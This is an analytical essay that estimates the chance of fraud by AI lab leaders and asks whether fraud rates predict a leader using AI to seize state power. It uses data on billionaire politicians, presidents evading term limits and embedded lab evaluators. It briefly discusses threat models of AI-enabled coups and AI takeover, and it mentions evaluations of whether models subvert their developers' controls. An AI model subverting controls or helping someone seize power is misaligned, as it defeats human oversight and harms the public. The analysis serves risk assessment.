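Using 7% instead of 10% gives a 30% chance of at least one fraud among the five, and using 14% gives 53%. At the startup rate, each company has a 1.85% chance of an exposed fraud over its life, so the chance of at least one among the five is about 9%. If only a third of startup frauds come to light, each company's chance of committing one is about 5.5%, and the chance for the group is about 25%.

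A 41% chance for the group sounds alarming, but it still leaves each company with a 90% chance of having no fraud under way.

Roughly 4% of large companies start a fraud each year. Compounded over ten years, that rate gives a 34% chance of fraud at a single company and an 87% chance at one or more of the five. Compounding the 10% instead would count a long fraud several times, giving 65% for a single company and near certainty for at least one of the five. Even the lower figures are probably too high, since they assume that a company with a clean record is as likely to start a fraud as one that has already committed several.

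The five labs' chances of fraud are unlikely to be independent. The labs compete for the same customers and staff, and a fall in investors' confidence would put several of them under pressure at once. Suppose each lab's chance of fraud is 2% in calm years and 18% in years of heavy pressure, and that the two kinds of year are equally common. Each lab's average chance is still 10%, but because frauds now tend to happen together, the chance of at least one in a year falls from 41% to 36%, while the chance of three or more rises from 0.9% to 2.2%.

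A company may also commit fraud without its chief executive being involved. The 41% falls to 31% if chief executives are involved in 72% of frauds, as in the SEC's accounting cases, and to 23% if they are involved in only half. The lower figure may be more accurate for companies as large as Alphabet.

### Reasons to raise or lower the estimate

Hot funding markets are a reason to raise the estimate for some labs. An increase of one standard deviation in startup valuations was followed by 27% more fraud, which would raise the 1.85% estimate to about 2.3%. This adjustment could apply to Anthropic, which first raised money during the venture capital boom of 2021, but it is barely relevant to Meta or Alphabet today.

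Founder control of the board should raise the fraud estimate for a startup by only about a quarter. Neither Altman nor Amodei controls his company's board alone. Musk and Zuckerberg do have control, but their companies are not much like small startups.

Secrecy mostly affects whether fraud is detected. The estimate that one in three frauds is detected comes from companies that had to publish audited accounts, so it may be too high for false claims about an unreleased model.

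On the other hand, reporters watch the leading labs closely, and the labs have rich rivals who are willing to sue. Musk's suit against OpenAI produced sworn testimony about Altman that no journalist could have compelled. This scrutiny may deter some frauds, and it makes the absence of an exposed fraud stronger evidence that there was none. Suppose there was a 10% chance that a lab committed a fraud several years ago, and nobody has found one. The chance falls to about 7% if a third of such frauds would have come to light by now, and to under 4% if two-thirds would have. The absence of an exposed fraud is much weaker evidence about the past year, because most frauds take longer than that to surface.

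### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to Anthropic, partly so they could check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Altman soon made a similar pledge for OpenAI. Such evaluators could catch a leader whose public statements about a model contradict the lab's own records.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had started work. The team's six members use company equipment in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

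In August, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR read the private version of the same report and found a difference. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that it was plausible the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

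This episode is weak evidence of dishonesty, because the public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate and the company itself gave METR the document that revealed the missing caveat. It is better evidence that outsiders with access can find such gaps. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also disagreed with the company on a more serious point. METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

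But the public can't check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to disclose this and to publish its main conclusions about risk. When a British House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic declined to provide the redacted material, saying it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, accepted in the company's reply that this makes METR's work hard to verify.

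Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Its published disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence that these ties don't stop it from criticizing the company. Gyges's other objection, that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke, is harder to answer. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its government examiners.

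OpenAI's assessors have less access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one safety researcher said that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) says that its access is not "employee-like". The pilot lasts six weeks, OpenAI approves its staff, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

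Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time, and Transluce plans a follow-up with broader access in early 2027. The shortfall after two months is weak evidence that Altman never meant the pledge. Access that was still this narrow a year later would be stronger evidence.

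Under one of Transluce's terms, its complete, unredacted findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Directors will therefore receive some information that Altman's staff have not edited, which could make it harder for a chief executive to mislead the board.

The assessors mostly study models, though, not executives. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions for its team of six, all about whether models try to subvert their developers' controls and whether anyone would notice. An assessor working on these questions would be unlikely to discover that a leader had inflated revenue or hidden a conflict of interest. It might come across a dispute like the one Mira Murati described over OpenAI's internal safety review. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish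 it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

A clean report should therefore lower the estimated chance that a lab has lied about its models' safety much more than the estimated chance that it has committed any kind of fraud. Suppose assessors would catch half of all lies about a model's safety, but such lies make up only a fifth of frauds at AI labs. They would then catch one fraud in ten, and a clean report would lower a 10% chance of fraud to about 9%. If the 10% were instead the chance that the lab had lied about its models' safety, the same report would lower it to about 5%.

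### How one documented deception changes the estimate

A well-documented lie by a particular leader can change the estimate more than any of these adjustments. The table shows how the estimate changes when such evidence is two, five or twenty times as common among leaders who commit fraud as among those who don't.

| Starting chance | Twice as common | Five times | Twenty times |
|---|---|---|---|
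| 1% | 2% | 5% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 10% | 23% | 54% |
| 10% | 18% | 36% | 69% |

Comparing AI lab leaders with the heads of large public companies instead of startups raises the starting chance of fraud from 5.5% to 10%. Evidence that is twenty times as common among fraudulent leaders as among honest ones raises the 10% to 69%. An untested complaint might belong in the first column, while a forged safety report, with proof that the leader ordered it, might belong in the last column or be stronger evidence than the table covers.

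The jury verdict over Musk's tweet about Twitter is harder to classify. Few honest executives receive such a verdict, but the jury could have based this one on recklessness rather than intent to deceive, and Musk has appealed. Nobody has measured how often executives who receive such verdicts go on to deceive other people, so any ratio would be a judgement.

Strong evidence about one leader also changes the estimate for the group. If one lab's chance of fraud rises to 69% and the other four stay at 10%, the chance of fraud at at least one of the five rises from 41% to 80%. The estimates for the other four should probably rise too, because a fraud at one lab suggests that the whole industry is under pressure. In the earlier example of calm and pressured years, discovering a fraud at one lab makes it 90% likely that the year is pressured. Each of the other labs then has a 16% chance of a fraud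 under way, even with no new evidence about its leader.

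## Business tycoons who gained state power

Fraud rates count executives who deceive investors, but not business leaders who go on to run a government. Rich people who entered politics are a better comparison for the fear that leaders of AI labs could gain state power, although most of them broke no law by seeking office.

### How many billionaires enter politics

In *Billionaire Politicians* (2023), Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts looked for every formal political post that the 2,072 people on Forbes magazine's 2017 list of billionaires had sought or held by the end of 2020. They counted elected offices, cabinet posts and ambassadorships, but not campaign donations or seats on advisory panels. They also didn't count 37 people whose political careers came before their wealth.

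That left 242 billionaires, or 11.7% of the list, who had sought or held office, and 234 of them had held it. The researchers name eight who became president or prime minister, about 0.4% of the list.

The charity Oxfam's newer figure is lower because it covers a single year. Luhby's *Billionaires are 4,000 times more likely to hold public office* reports that 74 of 2,027 billionaires (3.6%) held executive or legislative office in 2023.

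Billionaires won 158 of the 198 direct elections that Krcmaric and colleagues found, or 80%. A billionaire who decided to run tomorrow would probably have a lower chance, because rich candidates can wait for a race they expect to win, and the count includes each re-election of a popular incumbent.

Rates of political entry differ enormously between countries.

| Country | Billionaires | Sought or held office | Rate |
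|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 569 | 21 | 3.7% |
| Russia | 94 | 20 | 21.3% |
| Mainland China | 319 | 116 | 36.4% |
| All others | 1,090 | 85 | 7.8% |

Nearly half of the 242 billionaires who had sought or held office were from China. Excluding China lowers the worldwide rate from 11.7% to 7.2%. Across all the countries in the data, about 29% of billionaires in autocracies had sought or held office, compared with about 5% in democracies.

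A post in an autocracy often brings little power. Almost all Chinese billionaires who hold office sit in a parliament or an advisory body that approves what the Communist Party has already decided. A seat gives them useful contacts and a sign of official approval. In Russia, billionaires can take office to show loyalty to Vladimir Putin and keep their fortunes. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, once the country's richest man, fell out with Putin, spent a decade in prison and lost most of his wealth. A billionaire who accepts a post from such a ruler may be submitting to the state, so Russian and Chinese rates of officeholding are a poor guide to how often tycoons take over the state.

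Billionaires in democracies have easier ways to get what they want. Elon Musk gave at least $132 million to help Donald Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 election, according to Fortune (2026). The dataset excludes donations, so the American figure of 3.7% understates how many billionaires influence politics. The figure is also out of date, because Trump chose several billionaires for his second government, as Good Authority's *Trump is filling his cabinet with billionaires. We’re not surprised* (2024) describes. But 3.7% is far too high as a measure of danger, because it includes ambassadors and losing candidates. Only one of the 569 American billionaires became president.

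One advantage of open candidacy over hidden influence is disclosure. Krcmaric and colleagues found that 98% of democracies with billionaires require politicians to disclose their finances or conflicts of interest, compared with 23% of autocracies with billionaires. A donor who works through private friendships may never have to disclose anything.

### Why business people run and how they govern

A business owner who wants favours can lobby politicians for them or take office and save the cost of lobbying. Gehlbach, Sonin and Zhuravskaya (2010), in *Businessman Candidates*, argue that business owners run for office mainly where voters can't hold politicians to account, because they get few favours where accountability is strong. Businessmen ran for governor more often in Russian regions with less media freedom and less open government, which fits this argument. But where accountability was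 weak and office was especially lucrative, professional politicians crowded them out.

In Thailand, the businesses with most to gain from political power were those that relied on government concessions. *Big Business Owners in Politics* (Bunkanwanicha and Wiwattanakantang, 2008) examines the country's 100 richest families at the 2001 election, which made the telecoms tycoon Thaksin Shinawatra prime minister. The thirteen families with a member running drew an average of 22.9% of their revenue from government concessions, compared with 2.5% for the other families. For Thaksin's family the figure was 94%.

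After the tycoons took power, the average market value of their companies rose from 0.92 to 3.14 times book value (assets minus debts in the accounts), and they outperformed companies owned by other rich families. Investors were right to expect favours. The researchers found that the tycoons' companies received lower taxes and licence fees, new state contracts, and barriers that kept competitors out. The connected companies' market share grew by about half.

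The political scientist David Szakonyi found similar gains in Russia. *Businesspeople in Elected Office* (2018) found that a connection to a winning politician raised a company's revenue by 60% and its profitability by 15% over a term, mainly through access to officials. A separate study by Szakonyi (2018) used data on more than 33,000 mayors and legislators to compare places where business people narrowly won with places where they narrowly lost. The winners spent more on roads and transport and left health and education spending unchanged.

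The share of US federal elected offices held by former senior executives and company owners rose from 13.3% in 1980 to 22.6% in 2018, according to an article in ProMarket. Evidence from close elections in the same article shows that these politicians shift policy towards business.

Much of this is legal, and voters may want better roads. The research is good evidence that business people in office help business, but it does not measure whether they try to escape elections or the courts.

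### Five tycoons compared

Five of the billionaires who led governments are well known for mixing business with power.

| Leader | Source of wealth | Route to the top | Loss or return of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silvio Berlusconi, Italy | Property and television | Founded a party, won in 1994 | Resigned for the last time in 2011 after losing his majority |
| Thaksin Shinawatra, Thailand | Telecoms | Founded a party, won in 2001 | Removed by a military coup in 2006 |
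| Andrej Babiš, Czech Republic | Farming, food and chemicals | Founded a party, won in 2017 | Lost in 2021, returned in December 2025 |
| Bidzina Ivanishvili, Georgia | Banking and metals in Russia | Founded a party, won in 2012 | Resigned as prime minister in 2013 but still dominates the ruling party |
| Donald Trump, United States | Property, television and the use of his name | Took over an existing party, won in 2016 | Lost in 2020, returned in January 2025 |

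Money helped them. According to Brookings' *Billionaires win when they run for office around the world*, Ivanishvili's fortune equalled a third of Georgia's annual economic output, and voters often see billionaires as too rich to be bought.

None of the five had a criminal conviction for business fraud when he first led a government, but most had faced serious accusations. An Italian court found in 1990 that Berlusconi had lied under oath about belonging to a secretive Masonic lodge, though an amnesty cancelled the offence. Thailand's anti-corruption commission accused Thaksin of having hidden assets while in office in 1997. He called it an honest mistake, and judges dismissed the charge by eight votes to seven after he became prime minister. Ten days after winning the 2016 election, Trump agreed to pay $25 million to settle claims that Trump University had defrauded its students. He did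 not admit wrongdoing.

Czech police charged Babiš in the same month as his 2017 victory. They alleged that a farm and conference centre called Stork's Nest had hidden its links to his company, Agrofert, to get a European subsidy of about €2 million meant for small businesses. A trial court acquitted him in 2023 and again in 2024, but an appeals court set aside both verdicts. Ivanishvili's main penalty before taking office was a fine of about $90 million, later halved, for breaking party-funding rules. The fine is harder to interpret because the government he was trying to defeat was still in power.

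Courts later made stronger findings about three of them. In 2013, Italy's highest court upheld Berlusconi's conviction for tax fraud at his television company, and he lost his Senate seat as a result. Thaksin went to prison for using his position to benefit his own businesses and for illegally approving a lottery. He was paroled after eight months, and a royal pardon ended his sentence in June 2026, according to ABC News' *Former Thai prime minister Thaksin Shinawatra freed early from parole* (2026).

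A New York jury convicted Trump in 2024 of falsifying business records, but the judge imposed no punishment. In a separate civil case, a judge found that he had exaggerated the value of his properties to lenders. In 2025, an appeals court threw out the penalty of roughly half a billion dollars but left the finding of liability in place. Trump appealed in both cases.

### What they did with their offices

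A leader can benefit from office without giving an order. *Market-Based Lobbying* (DellaVigna, Durante and colleagues, 2016) found that companies moved advertising towards Berlusconi's television network, Mediaset, while he governed. The shift was larger among companies in heavily regulated industries, which had more to gain from pleasing him. The paper estimates that the shift added €1 billion to Mediaset's profits between 1993 and 2009. Prosecuting anyone for this would be very difficult, since each advertiser could say it chose Mediaset for its audience.

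Other benefits came through legislation. Berlusconi's majority narrowed the crime of false accounting in 2002, which helped end some of the cases against him. It also passed two laws shielding him from trial while in office, but the Constitutional Court struck down both. In January 2006 Thailand raised the limit on foreign ownership of telecoms companies, and within days Thaksin's family sold its stake in their company to Singapore's state investment fund for about $1.9 billion, tax-free. He still faced a large tax dispute twenty years later, according to the South China Morning Post's *Thailand’s Thaksin officially free but faces new multimillion tax battle* (2026). In 2024 Georgia's ruling party passed a law letting people bring offshore assets home without paying tax. Critics said it was written for Ivanishvili, who had reason to fear Western sanctions.

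Babiš put his Agrofert shares in a trust in February 2026. That September, the European Commission said the trust did not resolve his potential conflict of interest and confirmed that it had suspended some subsidy payments to Agrofert companies (Májek, *Komise potvrdila možný střet zájmů Babiše*, 2026). The known sum, €3.18 million, is small for a company of Agrofert's size. Babiš said the Commission's opinion did not interest him. He maintains that he neither owns Agrofert nor benefits from it (Domácí Politika, *Babišův svěřenský fond podle Komise střet zájmů neřeší*, 2026). Trump kept ownership of his companies as president, and Fortune quotes a denial that he or his family "have ever engaged, or will ever engage, in conflicts of interest".

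The five differed more in how they treated the press, courts and elections. Italy's public broadcaster dropped three presenters after Berlusconi publicly criticised them in 2002, but he gave up power when he lost the 2006 election. In leaked recordings from 2017, Babiš discussed stories about his rivals with a journalist at a newspaper he owned, but he too left office after losing an election. Phongpaichit (2003), in *Corruption, Governance and Globalisation*, credited Thaksin with efforts to reduce petty graft but accused him of trying to reverse recent victories by Thailand's watchdogs. Thaksin also promoted former classmates in the armed forces, but the army still overthrew him.

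Trump pressed state officials and his vice president to overturn his 2020 defeat. Federal prosecutors charged him over this, then dropped the case after he won the 2024 election, so no jury decided it. In Georgia, the ruling party passed a law against "foreign agents", and in 2025 it asked the Constitutional Court to ban the main opposition parties.

Ratings by Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries' political rights and civil liberties, broadly match these differences. Freedom House kept rating Italy and the Czech Republic "Free" during these leaders' terms, although it lowered Italy's separate press rating to "Partly Free" in 2004. It downgraded Thailand to "Partly Free" in its 2006 report, before the coup. The United States' score fell from 89 out of 100 to 83 during Trump's first term, and Georgia's fell from 64 to 55 between the 2017 and 2025 reports. These scores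 rest on experts' judgements and describe whole countries. The United States' score had already fallen by five points between 2010 and Trump's first inauguration, so he can't be responsible for all of its decline since 2010.

All five men's supporters say the accusations are political, and they are sometimes partly right. A panel appointed by the coup leaders investigated Thaksin's wealth, and parties allied with him kept winning elections because many poor voters valued policies such as cheap health care. Berlusconi's supporters blamed left-wing magistrates and noted that most of his trials ended without a conviction, though several ended only because the time limit had expired. Trump says he had every right to dispute the 2020 result. Ivanishvili's allies say his party has kept Georgia out of a war with Russia, and his victory in 2012 brought the country's first peaceful transfer of power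 through an election. But winning votes doesn't show that a leader kept his business separate from his office, and a biased prosecutor can still bring a well-founded case.

### Whether earlier misconduct predicted later abuse

All five men first took power through elections. The abuses they are accused of relied mostly on the powers of their positions, such as passing laws, appointing allies and regulating industries, and none of them needed a private army. If an AI lab's leader followed the same path, the first step would probably be legal.

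The billionaire dataset can't show how general this pattern is. It sorts routes to office into direct election, indirect election and appointment, with no category for coups. Forbes also leaves out rulers whose wealth can't be separated from their political power, so a tycoon who seized a country might no longer appear on its list.

The five cases also don't show that dishonest business people become dangerous rulers. Georgia's score fell further than America's, yet no court seems to have found Ivanishvili guilty of business fraud. In 2022 a Bermuda court found that a Credit Suisse banker had defrauded him. In 2007 Chile's securities regulator fined Sebastián Piñera, another of the eight billionaires who led governments, for buying an airline's shares when he had inside information about its results. But he later served two separate terms as Chile's president and left on schedule both times.

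Berlusconi, Thaksin, Babiš, Ivanishvili and Trump are also famous partly because of the accusations against them, so they are not a fair sample. Using all eight leaders would help only a little. Suppose four of the eight had a record of business misconduct, four later abused their power, and three of those four abusers had such a record. Chance alone would produce a link at least that strong about 24% of the time.

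The evidence on each leader is uneven too. Prosecutors and journalists examine a prime minister's old business deals much more closely than those of a billionaire who stayed out of politics, but a leader in power can sometimes block a case. A fair test would cover all 242 billionaire politicians and compare the conduct in office of those with and without a known history of misconduct before they entered politics. Krcmaric and colleagues recorded the politicians' offices and parties, but not misconduct.

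## Whether fraud rates predict a seizure of political power

Someone who seizes political power takes control of a state, or of powers that belong to it, by unlawful or deceptive means. Winning an election doesn't count, so the routes by which tycoons such as Silvio Berlusconi first reached office fall outside the definition. Using fraud rates to judge the danger of a seizure requires an argument that the two are connected. It helps to split the risk into three parts:

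chance of a seizure = chance of an opportunity × chance that a leader with an opportunity tries × chance that the attempt succeeds

Suppose a lab's leader has a 10% chance of getting an opportunity to seize political power, a 5% chance of trying if the opportunity comes, and a 20% chance of succeeding if they try. The chance that they seize power is then 0.1%.

Fraud rates are at most evidence about the second factor, the chance that a leader with an opportunity to seize power would try. They don't help estimate the first factor, which depends on how powerful AI becomes, how far one lab gets ahead of the others and how closely governments watch it. They don't help with the third either, because success depends on whether soldiers, officials, courts and the public go along. A practised liar might be better at hiding an attempt, but fraud rates don't measure how well executives lie.

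That chance is different from the chance that a leader is planning a seizure now. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research group in Oxford, names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage a coup with AI. It says that leaders might consider a coup only if they had a clear opportunity. A leader could therefore have no such ambition today and still try later.

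### Whether dishonesty carries over

If some people are dishonest in general, those who deceive investors should also be more likely to deceive a government. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether traits such as honesty shape people's behaviour everywhere or whether behaviour depends mostly on the situation. Too few executives have staged coups to test the idea directly, but researchers have compared executives' private conduct with their conduct at work.

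In *Executives' "Off-The-Job" Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk*, Davidson, Dey and Smith (2012) used background checks to compare the chief executives of 109 companies in SEC accounting fraud cases with those of 109 similar companies with no known fraud. About 20% of the chief executives at the fraud companies had a legal record before the fraud began, compared with 4.5% at the others. The offences ranged from speeding to domestic violence. Twelve chief executives at the fraud companies, and none at the others, had a record of serious offences, such as drunk driving or drug felonies.

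The records were linked to deliberate deception but not to mistakes. Among companies that had made unintentional accounting errors, 8% of chief executives had a record, about the same as the 7% at companies without such errors. The researchers looked more closely at 75 of the fraud companies. The SEC had named 48 of their chief executives as perpetrators, and 31% of those 48 had a record. Judging by the totals, only about 11% of the other 27 did. The journal version, published by Davidson and colleagues in 2015, reports the same link between legal records and fraud.

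*Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings* (Griffin, Kruger and Maturana, 2019) used a different sign of private dishonesty, being a paying customer of Ashley Madison, a website for married people seeking affairs. A hack exposed the site's customer records in 2015. The researchers used them to compare how often people with and without a record of professional misconduct had paid for the site.

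| Group | Private conduct | Share among those with professional misconduct | Share in the comparison group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | Earlier legal record | 20% | 4.5% | 4.4 |
| Chicago police officers | Paid for Ashley Madison | 2.9% | 1.3% | 2.2 |
| Financial advisers | Paid for Ashley Madison | 3.3% | 1.4% | 2.4 |
| People the SEC had sued, compared with senior executives | Paid for Ashley Madison | 4.0% | 1.8% | 2.2 |

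Companies whose chief executive or finance chief had paid for the site were also more than twice as likely to face a securities class action or misstate their accounts. That result is based on only 95 executives.

These studies support the idea that dishonesty carries over from private life to work, but most offenders did not show the signs the studies used. Four-fifths of the chief executives at fraud companies had no legal record, and 96% of the people the SEC had sued had not paid for Ashley Madison. A clean private life is therefore weak evidence of honesty at work. Both studies also include only misconduct that came to light, and people with messy private lives may be easier to catch.

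Kutter found weaker links between different kinds of corporate offence. When a chief executive's companies committed more workplace safety offences, they also tended to commit more environmental and employment offences. But none of these three kinds was associated with more financial offences, and some were associated with fewer. When Kutter looked only at accounting fraud and other securities violations, who the chief executive was made no significant difference.

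If a leader's tendency to break pollution rules doesn't extend to accounting rules, it is hard to assume that a tendency to falsify accounts extends to overthrowing a government. But Kutter's study is a weak test of dishonesty, because a company can break a safety rule without lying. Financial offences also made up only 1.9% of the 28,590 violations in the data, so there were few cases in which to detect a pattern.

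Fraud and seizures of power could also be linked even if no dishonest trait in leaders causes both, because weak oversight makes both easier. A board that never checks what its chief executive says might miss falsely reported revenue and improper use of the lab's most powerful models. But a lab can have excellent auditors and still let one person control its models, so it would be better to examine that control directly than to infer it from a fraud rate.

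### How a seizure differs from fraud

Most accounting fraud hides a shortfall, and it often grows by small steps from an optimistic figure. *Boiling the Frog Slowly* (Suh, 2018) sorts finance executives' accounts of how they became involved in fraud into five types. In three, the executives said they had followed colleagues, complied with colleagues' requests or identified with a core group. In the fourth, they described the fraud as an accidental result of trying to fix a chaotic accounting system. Only the fifth involved a deliberate decision, and even those executives said they were trying to help the company. Offenders have reason to make themselves look better, but accident would be a much less plausible explanation for overthrowing a government.

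A seizure of power has also traditionally required force or many accomplices, and failure could mean life in prison or death. An executive willing to book next year's sales early might still be horrified by the idea of seizing power.

The difference may be smaller for AI lab leaders. In the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025), Davidson, a co-author of Forethought's report, says he doesn't think anyone is planning an AI-enabled coup today. He expects leaders to gain control over AI bit by bit, because more influence helps them get things done. A leader could therefore drift towards dangerous power much as executives drift into fraud. Forethought also warns that AI could replace many of the people whose cooperation a coup has always needed.

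Fear of losing control of the AI could still deter a leader. On episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, argued that lab leaders have comfortable lives and would worry that an AI they believed was loyal actually had its own goals. He suggested that even a 5% chance of that might put them off. Davidson replied that a company already willing to deploy such a system might not see much extra risk, but he agreed that the worry would help if companies took it seriously.

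None of the 2,206 people in Karpoff, Lee and Martin's study of financial misrepresentation is well known to have later tried to take over a government, and any such attempt would probably be notorious. If none did, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such attempts is about 0.14%, or one in 700.

But almost none of these people ever had the means to seize power. If one in 1,000 had a real opportunity and all of those tried, there would still be an 11% chance of seeing no attempts among 2,206 people. If only half of those with an opportunity tried, the chance would be 33%. The absence of attempts is therefore good evidence that dishonest executives rarely try to seize power, but weak evidence about what they would do if they had the opportunity.

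Tom Davidson makes a similar point about soldiers in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, saying that military coups have been common when people could get away with them. But officers who command troops are also a selected group, and coups have been very rare in stable democracies.

### Presidents who try to stay in office

Presidents who reach the end of their last permitted term are another possible reference class. Unlike most executives, they already have political power and a chance to keep it against the rules. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) covers 234 incumbents in 106 countries since 2000. About a third of those who reached the end of their last permitted term tried to stay in power. Outside the world's strongest democracies, about half did.

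About two-thirds of the attempts succeeded, so roughly 22% of the presidents who reached the limit got around it. Popular resistance caused most of the failures. The Colombian Constitutional Court was the only court to stop an attempt, and courts helped in 30% of the successful ones.

These rates are much higher than any in the fraud data, but the attempts they count were milder than a violent coup. None of the presidents ignored the constitution outright. About two-thirds of the attempts involved amending it, which can be legal if enough legislators or voters agree. Others relied on friendly judges or a successor the president could control. Counting only plainly unlawful attempts would give a much lower rate.

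The rate must also be much lower in the strongest democracies. If a third of all presidents who reached the term limit tried to evade it, and half of those outside the strongest democracies did, the simplest explanation is that about a third of the presidents led strong democracies and almost none of them tried. Since the leading American labs operate in a long-established democracy, the one-third figure could be far too high for their leaders.

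A lab's leader would also have to gain powers they had never held, whereas a president already commands officials and soldiers and can often present a longer term as the will of the voters. Unlike company heads, presidents lose office on a fixed date, and some may fear prosecution afterwards.

Fraud is more relevant to company heads than to presidents. Davidson told AXRP that a president seizing power can act openly and claim a legitimate reason, while a company's leader would probably depend on secrecy. A willingness to deceive directors and officials might therefore matter more for a lab leader than for a president seeking a third term.

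Another possible comparison is the self-coup, in which a leader who legally took office removes the checks on their own power. Alberto Fujimori of Peru closed Congress in 1992 with the army's support, and later argued that a new constitution had reset his term limit. But self-coups are hard to count because many have no clear starting point. Davidson describes Venezuela's as a gradual change from a healthy democracy to an authoritarian state. The term-limit figures are only a partial substitute, since a president can dismantle the courts or the legislature years before a term ends.

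### Published estimates

Researchers have mostly relied on judgement to estimate the chance of an AI-enabled coup. In the Future of Life Institute interview, published in July 2025, Davidson guessed that the United States had about a 10% chance of one in the next 30 years, and that existing political trends without AI would give about a 2% chance of a coup. Davidson repeated the 10% on AXRP that August, without a time limit, and called it "very made up". Both 10% estimates cover coups by political leaders as well as by companies, so the chance of a coup by a lab's leader must be lower.

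On AXRP, Davidson explained the estimate as a series of steps. He thought some were fairly likely, such as a very small number of companies developing superintelligent AI. Two seemed less likely than not, at roughly 40% each. One was that a leader would do something egregious, and the other was that it would work. Together these give:

40% × 40% = 16%

The remaining steps would need a combined probability of about 63% to bring this down to 10%. Davidson then wondered whether the answer should be higher, because a coup could come from either a company or the government.

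The first 40% is close to the second factor, the chance that a leader with an opportunity tries, but Davidson also allowed for new safeguards removing the opportunity before anyone could use it. The chance of trying if the opportunity remained would therefore have to be higher than 40%. His example of a company leader using AI for influence was Musk, who he said had changed the instructions for xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make it promote political views Musk liked. That is some evidence of a wish for influence, but it is far less extreme than a coup.

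Members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, guessed that the chance of a chief executive using AI to become a dictator is between 2% and 20%, provided that AI itself doesn't take over first. If the chance of an AI takeover were 30%, the overall range would be 1.4% to 14%. The chance would be higher if small groups counted as well as individuals.

The group published these guesses without a calculation, alongside a scenario in which a chief executive takes power. It assumed that this person is power-hungry and left readers to decide how doubtful that is. The scenario therefore shows what might happen if a chief executive were power-hungry, but it isn't evidence of how common such executives are. The AI Futures Project also notes that a leader might need unreasonable confidence in the AI's loyalty, which could discourage an attempt.

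The founders of OpenAI worried about this too. The AI Futures Project quotes an email from Ilya Sutskever to Musk, released in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, in which Sutskever warned against creating "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". The email also mentions a fear that Demis Hassabis could create an AI dictatorship. But suspicion of a partner or a rival is weak evidence of what either would do.

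Davidson's 10% lies within the AI Futures Project's range, but the two estimates are not independent. The AI Futures Project drew heavily on Forethought's report and thanked Davidson for feedback. Neither Davidson nor the AI Futures Project uses fraud rates to explain their estimate.

### What a proven fraud would change

Suppose a leader who has the opportunity to seize power has a 1% chance of trying, and that proven fraud is three times as common among leaders who would try as among those who wouldn't. Proof that this leader committed fraud would then raise the chance from 1% to about 3%, because the odds would rise from 1:99 to 3:99.

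Both the ratio of three and the starting chance are invented. The ratio is between the 2.2 and 4.4 found in the studies of private conduct, but the true ratio for a coup could be much closer to one. The starting chance is even less certain. If it were one-third, as it is for presidents at the end of their terms, the same proof of fraud would raise it to 60%.

A higher fraud rate among lab leaders in general would change much less. Suppose 10% of them have committed fraud and the average chance of trying to seize power is 1%. With a ratio of three, the chance is about 2.9% for those who have committed fraud and 0.8% for the rest. If 20% had committed fraud instead, and those two chances stayed the same, the average would rise only to about 1.2%.
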